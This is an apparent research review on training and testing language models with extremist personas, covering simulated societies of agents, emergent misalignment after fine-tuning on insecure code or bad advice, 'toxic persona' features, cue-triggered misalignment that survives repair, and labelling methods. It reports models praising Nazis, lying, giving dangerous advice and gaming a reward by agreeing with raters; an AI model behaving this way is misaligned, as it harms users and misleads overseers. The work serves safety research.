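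Synthetic text might still help, because in Li and colleagues' explanation the frequency of a feature matters, not whether the examples contain new information. Personas could make hateful language more frequent, and text from a large model's personas could contain information that a smaller model lacks. But the feature would then represent whatever the personas express, which for caricatures is mostly open abuse.

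The timing also differs. Li and colleagues added 4chan text during pretraining, roughly two billion tokens at the 10 per cent level, and made the model polite afterwards. Developers usually use persona data in post-training. If 1,000 personas each write ten texts of 300 words, that is only three million words, but the model is trained on them while its default character is taking shape. There may be no later stage to suppress the hatred, and harmful fine-tuning can affect behaviour well beyond the subject of the examples.

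The best share of hateful text may also change with the size of the model. Li and colleagues' models scored at most 32.8 per cent on an exam where guessing gives 25 per cent. A larger model has more dimensions and is trained on far more text, so it may represent toxicity well without any added hateful text. Ordinary web collections already include hateful material, as Nikolaev and Mattheis found in Dolma. A developer who starts with a model trained on such a collection is deciding whether to add more, and the comparison between 0 and 10 per cent is little help with that decision.

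Of the four roles for a repugnant persona, the evidence best supports using it to supply a viewpoint that the model learns to recognise or describe. Much of the benefit in these studies came from explained and labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues ran the closest direct test with personas, and their detector improved without learning to speak as an extremist.

Some evidence supports using such personas as simulated users. In Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues, an assistant responds to harmful requests, and adding these dialogues lowered compliance by 8.5 percentage points. But the people making those requests need not hold extremist beliefs. An assistant might refuse to help with an attack and still agree too readily with a calm user who blames a minority for the country's problems.

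Li and colleagues' experiment is the closest to training a model on an extremist's voice, because Olmo learned to predict the posts themselves. It supports such training only in pretraining and only if effective detoxification follows. Without a comparison to non-hateful forum text, it also can't show whether the hatred itself helped. None of these studies rewarded a model for pleasing hateful people, so they give no reason to use extremist personas as raters.

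## Extremist agents in simulated societies: what a sample without them misses

Extremist personas can be useful even when no model is trained on what they say. Researchers who simulate a society with language models can add a few extremists and observe how the other agents respond. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues did this with the EXAM (Extremist Agent Modeling) framework. They note that most simulations use typical personas, although a few persistent people can have a large effect on a real group.

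### Five extremists among 104 agents

An extremist agent in EXAM has three properties. It never changes its position (stance immovability), it changes the other agents more than they change it (asymmetric interaction), and its answers or actions are at the far end of the scale (behavioural extremity). The prompt sets the extremist's position and its exact answers, such as "always 7". Asymmetric interaction follows automatically, because any agent that moves at all has moved more than the extremist, so the informative result is how far the others move.

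Most runs have 104 agents, each linked to about six others, with five extremists at random places in the network. In the election scenario, the extremists believe that the system is rigged, campaign for an outsider and spread stories of fraud. In each round, the ordinary agents receive whatever has reached them through the network, rate their willingness to do six things from 1 to 7, and write a diary entry that they will see in later rounds. A run ends after five rounds, or earlier if the ratings have almost stopped changing. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds. They measured the result as drift:

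drift = σ × (final mean rating − starting mean rating)

Here σ is 1 if the extremists answer 7 and −1 if they answer 1, so a positive drift is always towards the extremists. The table gives the average over the six questions.

| Model | All agents, after round 1 | All agents, final | Ordinary agents, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
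| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With DeepSeek, for example, the average willingness to share an unverified claim of election fraud rose from 1.8 to 5.6.

The extremists' own answers account for very little of this. If five agents in 104 moved six points, from one end of the scale to the other, the mean would change by only 0.29. In the election scenario, the extremists' answers contributed 0.20, because the starting means were already partway towards those answers. With the first three models, the ordinary agents moved about two thirds of the way to the extremists' position.

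Claude's final figure is low because its agents, after moving almost as far as the others in the first round, went most of the way back. The election runs with the other three models stopped after two rounds because the agents' ratings had settled, so it is unclear whether those agents would have reversed later. In a financial scenario, DeepSeek's agents kept drifting towards the extremists for all five rounds.

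### Numbers, placement and repeated games

In the financial scenario, based on the subprime mortgage crisis, extremists urged everyone to withdraw their savings. The ordinary agents drifted by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. These figures cover the four of the six questions on which the conditions differed most.

The extremists' placement mattered little in an epidemic scenario, where they opposed vaccines and masks. Drift ranged from 3.11 to 3.66 across six combinations of placement and spreading rule. It was highest when the extremists had the best-connected positions and other agents could stop spreading the message. Under the default rule, drift was 3.15 with the best-connected positions and 3.16 with random ones. There are no error estimates, so the one high figure may be due to chance.

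The default spreading rule may explain why one extremist had as much effect as ten. Once the extremists' message reaches an agent, that agent keeps passing it on permanently, whether or not the agent believes it. Each agent has six neighbours, so a single source can reach all 104 agents in a few steps. Many people who hear a rumour never repeat it, so the contagion in the results is partly built into the simulation's rules.

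Chen and colleagues also had the agents play the prisoner's dilemma for five rounds with each of their neighbours. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The extremists always defected. Cooperation fell from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9 to 65.4 per cent with another model, GLM-4.7.

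Some of that fall is unavoidable, because five extremists with six neighbours each take part in about 30 of the 312 games in a round. But even if every opponent had always defected in return, those games could have lowered GPT-5.5's cooperation rate by only about 9 points, and it fell by 12.4. For GLM-4.7, they could have lowered it by only about 7.5 points, and it fell by 12.5. Ordinary agents must therefore have cooperated less with one another too. Their private notes suggest why. After playing an extremist, one agent wrote that "cooperation feels unsafe due to the high risk of exploitation", a conclusion that could apply to any opponent.

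### The missing comparison

The game results are more trustworthy than the opinion results because Chen and colleagues also ran the game without extremists. In the opinion scenarios, they compared the final ratings with ratings taken before any interaction, but never had the same agents discuss the election or the epidemic without extremists. Some of the drift may therefore have other causes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that agents sometimes change their answers on reflection alone, and EXAM's agents reflected in their diaries after every round.

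Seckin and colleagues used such a control. For each conversation in which one model tried to radicalise another model's persona, they ran a matching one in which the models discussed the same belief neutrally. Support for violent protest at first fell in both. After about ten turns, it was slightly but significantly higher in the persuasive conversations than in the neutral ones. Comparing support only with its starting level could have hidden that effect.

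Still, the extremists probably had some influence in EXAM. A general tendency to agree with statements would push every rating up, but the agents' ratings fell wherever the extremists answered 1. In the epidemic scenario, willingness to be vaccinated dropped from 5.3 to about 2.3 in most conditions, and an ordinary discussion of an outbreak is unlikely to have caused that drop. The results are therefore convincing evidence of the direction of the drift, but not of its size.

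The ordinary personas may also have been unusually easy to influence. The example Chen and colleagues print lists a woman's age, income, empathy and sense of duty, but no political views, so she has no position on the election to defend.

Adding political views can cause the opposite problem. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built 500 personas from an American election survey and let them interact on a simulated version of Twitter. With full descriptions, Democrats and Republicans hardly ever followed each other. The researchers then removed statements about whom the personas loved and hated, which party they belonged to and how they had voted, but kept their ideology and main concerns. The share of links that crossed party lines rose towards the 21.5 per cent found in a real network of American legislators. A few sentences in each persona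 can therefore make a simulated society too gullible or too divided.

### Comparisons with human groups

A stubborn minority can also influence people, but usually not such a small one. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, paid 194 people in ten online groups to agree with a series of partners on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on another. When the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. At 25 per cent or more, most of the group switched.

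In EXAM, 1 per cent was enough. The two tasks differ, since a rumour can spread from one person while a new name is useful only if others adopt it. On the other hand, political beliefs should be harder to change than names, because people have no deep convictions about what to call a stranger's face. When language models played the naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the minority needed to change the name ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model. With that much variation between models, no single correction can turn a result from simulated agents into a prediction about people.

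*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of how easily people and simulated agents are persuaded. The researchers recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in groups of four, then gave models each person's background and initial opinion and had them repeat the discussions. The spread of private opinions within a group (its standard deviation on a six-point scale) shrank by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents based on a small Llama model. One man distrusted the mainstream news before and after his discussion, but the agent simulating him said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Fine-tuning on the human conversations reduced the shrinkage to 0.06, so developers can partly correct this weakness.

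Newer models can still be influenced, though not by everyone. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models on estimates in a financial audit. A colleague's unsupported challenge changed the estimate in 11 of 12 model settings, a result we would not expect from research on human conformity. But the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never gave way to a client's finance chief pushing the company's preferred figure. Such models might resist someone who openly tries to recruit them but still follow a colleague who applies less pressure.

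The human evidence on the repeated game agrees better with EXAM. In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) had groups of 24 decide how much to pay into funds shared with their neighbours. In some groups, a computer secretly played four positions and never contributed, and the human players gave less than those in all-human groups. But four in 24 is a much larger share than five in 104, and in most of these networks every player had one of the four as a neighbour. The researchers also tested generous players planted close together, and only their direct neighbours gave more, but they didn't run that test with players who gave nothing.

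### Test populations and training populations

These comparisons make EXAM a poor guide to how far extremists would move a real electorate, but it is much better evidence that a test without extremists can be misleading. A developer who tested a team of GPT-5.5 agents only on ordinary personas would expect 95 per cent cooperation and would not see how a few persistent defectors affect that rate.

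Sampling in real proportions doesn't reliably solve this. A random sample of 104 people will miss a view held by one person in a hundred about 35 per cent of the time. If a single extremist can shift a simulation by almost three points, two fair samples could give different results. It is better to choose the number of extremists deliberately and run the test both with and without them. A generator optimised for coverage, like those in Persona Generators, can supply the personas.

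The same applies to hostile users of a single assistant. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, estimate that 0.9 per cent of user messages on chatbot comparison sites insult, threaten or try to coerce the assistant. At that rate, a test with 1,000 messages would include about nine hostile ones. Yet *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found that leading models did significantly worse with uncooperative simulated users, a weakness that polite test users wouldn't expose.

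None of this is evidence that developers should train a model to speak as an extremist, because Chen and colleagues prompted existing models and didn't train any. A developer can delete a repugnant persona's words after a test, but a model may learn to produce them if they enter its training data.

If a developer saved the conversations from such a simulation as training data, removing everything the five extremists wrote would not remove their views, because the ordinary agents had largely adopted them. A diary entry by the 33-year-old woman might defend spreading claims of election fraud, and the developer would find no sign of this in her persona's description.

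### Learning only the assistant's reply

A hostile persona can enter training more safely as a user to whom the assistant responds. Suppose the baker who wants a minority driven out asks an assistant to agree that his town would be safer without them. The developer can include his message as context but calculate the training error only on the reply:

loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | everything before wₜ), summed over the words wₜ of the reply

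The model learns what to write after the baker's words but gets no direct practice in writing them. This training is most useful when a test has already found a failure, such as an assistant that politely agrees with the baker's premise.

The developer then needs good replies to learn from. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) offers some evidence from real people who had posted toxic comments online and then talked to a chatbot about them. With the first set of approaches, 29 per cent of the conversations included hostility and 12 per cent showed some self-reflection from the user. With a later, more conversational set, 11 per cent included hostility and 34 per cent showed self-reflection. Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to be hostile after an assistant apologised, although that doesn't prove the apologies provoked them. A dataset full of apologetic replies to the baker could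 therefore teach a model the wrong habit.

A simulated extremist who talks with the model should not also judge its replies, because the model could raise its reward by agreeing with him. In *RLVER* (2025), the simulated users both talked with the model and supplied its reward. A model trained with more demanding and reserved users scored 66.4 on a test of emotional support, compared with 79.2 for one trained with ordinary users.

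Even without that mistake, training with difficult users doesn't always make an assistant better at handling them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reported gains with real customers, but *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes small models trained with simulated users who left out information. The models' performance dropped less with such users, but only because it was already lower with cooperative users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with a role-playing model did well only with the simulated user they had trained on. An assistant trained with a model fine-tuned to behave like a user did best with every simulator. An assistant could similarly learn to handle one model's caricature of the baker and fail with a real person who shares his views, so a developer should set aside some extremist personas,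 written by a different model, for testing.

The model may still learn from the baker's words even if they are left out of the loss. It has to process his argument to predict the reply, and if the reply restates the argument before answering it, the model gets practice in writing it. Dierking and colleagues found that models trained only to recognise a value became able to argue for it again. A developer should therefore check, before and after training, how readily the assistant produces such arguments without being asked.

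## Fine-tuning on harmful data: how a repugnant voice can spread through a model

Training a model to write as an extremist may change more than its ability to play extremists. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

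The training examples contained no politics, so a filter for extremism would have passed all of them. If training on bad code can have this effect, training on a few hundred hateful personas might too, and it would harm users who never asked for a persona.

### Why bad code might bring out a bad character

A common explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to play many characters by learning to continue any text, including a villain's lines. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how post-training then teaches it to play one of them, the assistant, while the others remain available. When a developer then trains the model on insecure code, it can learn only to write bad code, or it can shift towards a character who would sabotage people. In the second case, it also takes on that character's other behaviour.

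A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Treat the model as weighing two characters, one helpful and one malicious. Each training answer changes the odds that the malicious one is speaking:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

Suppose the odds of the malicious character against the helpful one start at 1 to 999. The malicious character puts a security hole in half of its programs, and the helpful one does so by accident in 1 per cent. Each insecure program multiplies the odds by 50, so after two of them the malicious character is more likely than the helpful one. Each secure program roughly halves the odds, so the malicious character becomes more likely over the course of training only if more than about 15 per cent of the programs are insecure. Real training adjusts billions of numbers and doesn't follow this formula, but the example shows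 why a small share of harmful data might have no visible effect while a larger share changes the whole character.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate models on correct and incorrect answers. The models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. One trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

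The researchers looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to represent one recognisable thing. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, while the models answered 44 test questions. They then took 1,000 features whose activity had risen, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and found that ten of them strongly controlled misalignment.

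The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o give harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, which suggests that the misaligned models had drawn on more than one kind of character.

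The steering results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the model's behaviour changed as a result. These results support the idea that the model had already learned a harmful character in pretraining and that fine-tuning on the bad advice made it more likely to use that character.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader that gave high scores to bad answers. The model received only scores, with no harmful text to imitate, but it still became misaligned in several fields. In its private reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". An extremist persona that only rates answers could therefore also influence a model's character. However, the grader rewarded bad answers consistently, whereas an extremist's ratings would usually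 make up a small part of a pool and often concern harmless subjects.

### A quick repair that may be incomplete

Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to reverse. When they trained the insecure-code model further on secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 steps of four examples each. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent, even though it was unrelated to the insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours fell but stayed slightly above their original level.

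Finishing with a few hundred ordinary conversations may not fully repair a model trained on extremist voices. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then behaved well on the usual test questions. But they again gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when a prompt included cues from the original training, such as an instruction to write the answer as Python code.

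The two findings are compatible, because the first team's main test questions contained no such cues. In persona data, the cue might be a prompt that begins with an invented person's biography, or a question about the group the extremists hate. A repaired assistant could answer tax questions correctly but still side with the baker who complains about his neighbours and wants a minority driven out.

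### Training on a character

Unlike a bad mechanic, an extremist persona has a consistent outlook that shows in everything it writes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up such an outlook more readily than a set of errors. They had GPT-5 play an openly evil assistant and answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on these answers, and other copies of the models on the incorrect advice from the OpenAI study.

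The evil answers caused far more misalignment, which spread to subjects outside the training data, but they hardly changed scores on the MMLU exam. The incorrect advice lowered those scores but caused almost no misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a disposition and not simply learned false facts.

The size of the gap may depend on the model, since the same kind of incorrect advice had made GPT-4o clearly misaligned. The evil answers were also more openly malicious, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a consistent character from that of greater harmfulness. Other evidence suggests that open harmfulness isn't the main cause. In tests on Qwen2.5, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 21.7 per cent after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 13.9 per cent after risky financial advice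 and 6.4 per cent after reckless advice on extreme sports, which was the most explicitly harmful of the three.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) also found little or no effect on general capabilities when they trained three open models to adopt 11 characters, one of them malevolent. A developer who checks only a model's benchmark scores after adding extremist personas could therefore miss a serious change in its character.

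Role-play training provides evidence closer to ordinary persona data. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of a Llama model, each to play one character. The original model refused 98.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the trained copies refused 74.8 per cent on average. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5 per cent, while the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9 per cent. Training on any character weakened refusals somewhat, but training on a villain usually weakened them much more.

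Each of those models learned a single character, so nothing in its training encouraged it to keep that character separate from its default persona. A model trained on 1,000 personas has to learn that the speaker changes, which might protect the assistant persona. The harm also varied by model. In a comparison based on ten characters, the average refusal rate across three tests fell by 22 percentage points for Llama, 13 for Qwen2.5 and about 7 for Gemma 2.

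### Villains in web text and villains in answers

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated which texts give rise to harmful characters. They repeated the search for features in four open models and selected 126 candidates by hand. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when strengthened individually. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3, represents requests for the assistant to become "uncensored" or evil. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the misalignment doesn't come merely from disturbing the model.

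The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many described fictional villains, domination or coercive control. Training on these documents did not produce emergent misalignment, which suggests that such content alone does not cause it. After light editing to fit a question-and-answer format, the human-written texts produced misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent in 32 per cent of its answers.

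When GPT-4o mini instead used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate reached about 10 per cent, with much less incoherence. For Gemma 3 under the same settings, the rate was 10.4 per cent with these pairs and 4.0 per cent with pairs inspired by randomly chosen documents. Both the subject and the form therefore mattered. Vetter and colleagues couldn't determine whether the form mattered because the text answered a question directly or because it used the model's own phrasing.

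This is a problem for persona data, which usually has both. It also limits what a developer can infer from Li and colleagues' work with human-written 4chan posts, since the same opinions may be more dangerous when a model rewrites them as an assistant's answers.

### Personas that lose their middle ground

Besides the assistant persona, harmful training may damage the other personas that developers wanted for diversity. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. They compared the original version of each model with one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. The secure-code version was a control, because any fine-tuning can make a model less stable.

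Every version played 100 personas from Persona Hub and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, answering each ten times. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers. The version trained on secure code did so in 48 per cent, and the version trained on insecure code in 73 per cent. All four model families showed the same pattern, giving extreme answers most often after training on insecure code.

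The personas also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as one divided by the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers. It fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, which means the answers varied roughly four times and two and a half times as much as before, respectively. In GPT-4o, a persona's repeated answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none in the original model.

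Much of the damage thus came from fine-tuning in general. The extra damage from harmful data is hard to explain as a loss of ability, because no model family showed a detectable drop on MMLU. In a separate check, all three versions of GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table without error. In two Qwen models trained with gentler settings, consistency fell by 38 to 47 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, compared with 26 per cent after fine-tuning on good medical advice.

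The researchers also examined Qwen3's internal representations of 1,000 personas. They estimated the number of independent ways in which these representations differed, using the formula for the effective size of a weighted sample with the amount of variation in each direction as the weights. In the model's last layer, this number fell by 10.5 per cent after insecure training, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure training. Averaged over all layers, the gap was only half a percentage point, so this evidence is weaker than the questionnaire results.

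Costa and Vicente call the damage persona-model collapse. In ordinary persona collapse, different personas give nearly the same answers. Here their average answers moved further apart, by 70 per cent across the four families, and the personas lost their intermediate views. Suppose a landlord with a mild prejudice and the baker both rate the statement that newcomers deserve equal treatment. An undamaged model might answer 2 as the landlord and 0 as the baker, while a damaged one might answer 0 as the landlord the first time and 5 the next.

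A developer could easily mistake this for success, because the mean distance between personas, one of the six measures that Paglieri and colleagues use, would probably rise as answers moved to the ends of the scale. To notice the problem, the developer would have to check whether the middle of the scale had emptied and whether personas gave the same answers twice. If extremist personas had this effect, adding them for diversity would leave the model less able to portray the many people whose views lie in between.

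When given no persona, most of the models trained on insecure code also gave high ratings on all five moral foundations, including care and fairness, which the original models had rated low when playing toxic characters. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that harmful training simply selects a villainous persona. Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona feature could partly reflect a model's failure to keep characters distinct. Both processes may occur together, and the evidence doesn't show which matters more.

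### How much harmful data it takes

The harmful data in these experiments were mostly insecure code, bad advice or the words of an evil assistant, and they usually made up the whole training set. None of the experiments trained a model on extremist personas. A developer who samples for diversity would have a small share of extremists among many ordinary people, each with a different biography, so the important question is how the effect changes with that share.

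Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the share of extremist personas in an otherwise diverse dataset and then tests the default assistant. Tang and colleagues probably came closest. Their model did worse on tests of bias and offensiveness as fictional villains made up more of its training data. But those tests were multiple-choice questions, which measure whether a model can identify offensive or biased conduct more than whether it behaves that way in conversation. They also tested no share between zero and 10 per cent, which was 2,545 examples.

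Results for other harmful data suggest that misalignment appears only above a threshold, at least on ordinary questions. With training sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues first saw mild misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when the model still passed every behavioural test, so measuring that feature might give developers an early warning.

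Two other sets of experiments suggest that small shares of harmful data can do harm that ordinary questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat and, separately, fish recipes containing poison with safe recipes. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In some, a friendly helper begins giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned or harmful answers.

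| Model and harmful examples | Share of the data | Ordinary conversation | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code among chat | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code among chat | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code among chat | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code among chat | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes among safe ones | 20% | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
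| GPT-4.1, stories with a harmful helper | 1.7% | 0% | 16% |

The cue was the instruction to answer in Python for code, any mention of fishing or the sea for recipes, and an insult from the user for the stories. Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment with the Python cue when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the data.

The two-character calculation can accommodate these results if we add a third character, who is malicious about code and helpful about everything else. This character fits a mixture of insecure code and friendly chat better than either of the others, so training favours it, and adding more friendly chat doesn't make it fit any worse.

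In the earlier example of a survey on political violence, very strong supporters made up 2 per cent of the personas if the developer copied the population and 20 per cent if the developer sampled every band equally. Harmful helpers made up about 2 per cent of the stories, so neither share is clearly safe. But the comparison is rough, because the harmful helpers all behaved in the same way after the same trigger. Extremists with different enemies and reasons would give a model a less consistent pattern to learn.

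The share may not be the best quantity to control. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst examples differ from one model to another, so two datasets with the same number of extremists could have different effects.

A direct experiment would not be difficult. A developer could train copies of a model on 10,000 texts by varied personas, with extremists writing 0, 0.2, 2 or 20 per cent of them. For other copies, the developer could replace the extremists with gentle but equally unusual personas, such as the woman who thinks picking flowers is wrong, to separate the effect of hatred from that of rarity. The tests would need to include ordinary questions, prompts that resemble the persona data, and repeated moral ratings by personas who aren't extremists.

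### Which characters the assistant takes after

*Story Imprinting* also suggests that extremists who come across as helpful might affect the assistant more than dismissive ones. In every training example, the user asked for a story and the model wrote it, so the assistant never spoke as the character. It still adopted some of the characters' habits. In one experiment, half the stories had helpful characters who mentioned bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and half had dismissive characters who mentioned crows. The researchers also swapped the animals to make sure neither was easier to learn. In later chats, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent.

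Models learned attitudes even when no character stated them. In some stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but his body language hinted that he disliked them. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after training on neutral stories. Deleting only the openly hateful sentences from an extremist's texts might therefore not stop a model from learning his attitude.

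Moral opinions also spread. In another set of stories, some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. When objects such as a Yale sweatshirt linked the first group to elite universities, GPT-4.1 later favoured the future in 54.8 per cent of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5 per cent when the universities were assigned at random. The researchers infer that the model represents its assistant persona as similar to people from elite universities. Even the stories with randomly assigned universities raised the model's choice of a future-focused charity from 16.3 to 69.2 per cent, so including both sides of a debate doesn't guarantee that the model's position won't shift.

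If extremists work the same way, the screaming caricature of the baker may influence the assistant less than an educated, courteous extremist who patiently answers questions. That would be awkward for developers, because the courteous persona better portrays someone who wins people over and is more useful to a student or a moderator. The same models had also kept the dismissive characters' habit, and talked about crows instead of bees when a system prompt asked for a dismissive persona. A model could likewise keep an extremist's views out of its default answers but express them when a user asks for someone like him.

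## Labelling repugnant personas instead of removing them

A developer who wants to keep extremist personas without letting them shape the assistant persona can label their texts. The model should then learn that the opinions in each text belong to its speaker. The speaker description used to generate a text can serve as its label if the developer keeps it in the training data and it indicates the speaker's views. A description that gives only a baker's age and town wouldn't be enough.

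### Two distributions instead of one

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 texts about newcomers to a town. Extremist personas wrote 200 of them, 180 of which are hostile. Other personas wrote 800, and 20 of those are hostile. Without labels, the model learns that 20 per cent of such texts are hostile. If the developer labels every text by an extremist, the model can learn two separate rates:

P(hostile | label) = 180 / 200 = 90 per cent

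P(hostile | no label) = 20 / 800 = 2.5 per cent

In ordinary use, the developer leaves the label out and gets the lower rate of 2.5 per cent. Deleting the extremist personas would have produced the same rate, but a model trained with the labels can still write as an extremist on request.

Failing to label hostile texts raises the default rate. If a classifier misses a quarter of the extremists' texts, 45 hostile texts join the unlabelled group, and the rate there rises to 65 in 850, or 7.6 per cent. A filter that missed the same texts would do no better. The opposite mistake does less harm with labels than with a filter. If the classifier mistakes a journalist for an extremist, a filter deletes her text, while a label keeps it but teaches the model to associate her reporting with extremism.

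A network uses the same parameters to produce labelled and unlabelled text, so training on labelled examples can also change its unlabelled behaviour. A new prompt may get a mixture of the two behaviours.

### Marking text during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this method, called conditional training, before the current interest in personas. The experiments used small models with 124 million parameters. A classifier rated each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a good or bad marker in front of it. When they generated text, they began with the good marker. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, with little effect on general ability. Filtering was the next best method they tried.

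Marking individual sentences worked much better than marking whole documents. That suits persona data, since the baker's advice on sourdough needs no warning. However, a toxicity classifier might miss his polite argument for expulsion, just as a filter might.

Models that trained normally at first, and saw the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training, ended up more toxic than models that saw them throughout. This is discouraging because developers usually add persona data in post-training, which is later still. Korbak and colleagues also found that labelling slightly reduced the variety of words in the output, which is awkward for anyone who uses personas to increase diversity. In ten rounds of automated attacks, models trained with labels were far less toxic than ordinary ones, but their toxicity was still rising at the end.

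In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA used plain sentences as labels, such as a statement that the following post is not toxic. About 4 per cent of their training samples were toxic. They labelled nine tenths of these, and labelled a further 31 per cent of the whole collection as harmless. They had each model continue a prompt 25 times to estimate the probability that at least one continuation would be toxic. Labelling reduced this probability by 61 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones.

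Most of that advantage depended on putting the harmless label in front of the prompt. The researchers attributed 54 percentage points of the reduction to this label, so without it the reduction would be about 7 per cent, less than filtering achieved. A developer who labels the extremists but not ordinary conversations shouldn't expect the larger reduction. A fixed system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant, could supply the label for ordinary conversations.

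Li and colleagues compared both kinds of NVIDIA label, a sentence and a numerical score, with their own method of adding 4chan text and steering the model afterwards. The labels roughly halved toxicity on Toxigen, but on Real Toxicity Prompts they reduced it only from 31.2 to 30.1 with one label and 28.3 with the other. Li and colleagues also object that inserting artificial strings distorts the language a model learns.

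Maini and colleagues used a label without writing it into the prompt. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe pages, so that the model learned to predict the tag wherever text was becoming harmful. As the model wrote, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. With rewritten pages and refusals also in the training data, the tags reduced compliance with harmful requests from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, measured after fine-tuning on maths. When the researchers introduced tags only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30 per cent. But that model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, so adding the tags late may not explain the whole difference.

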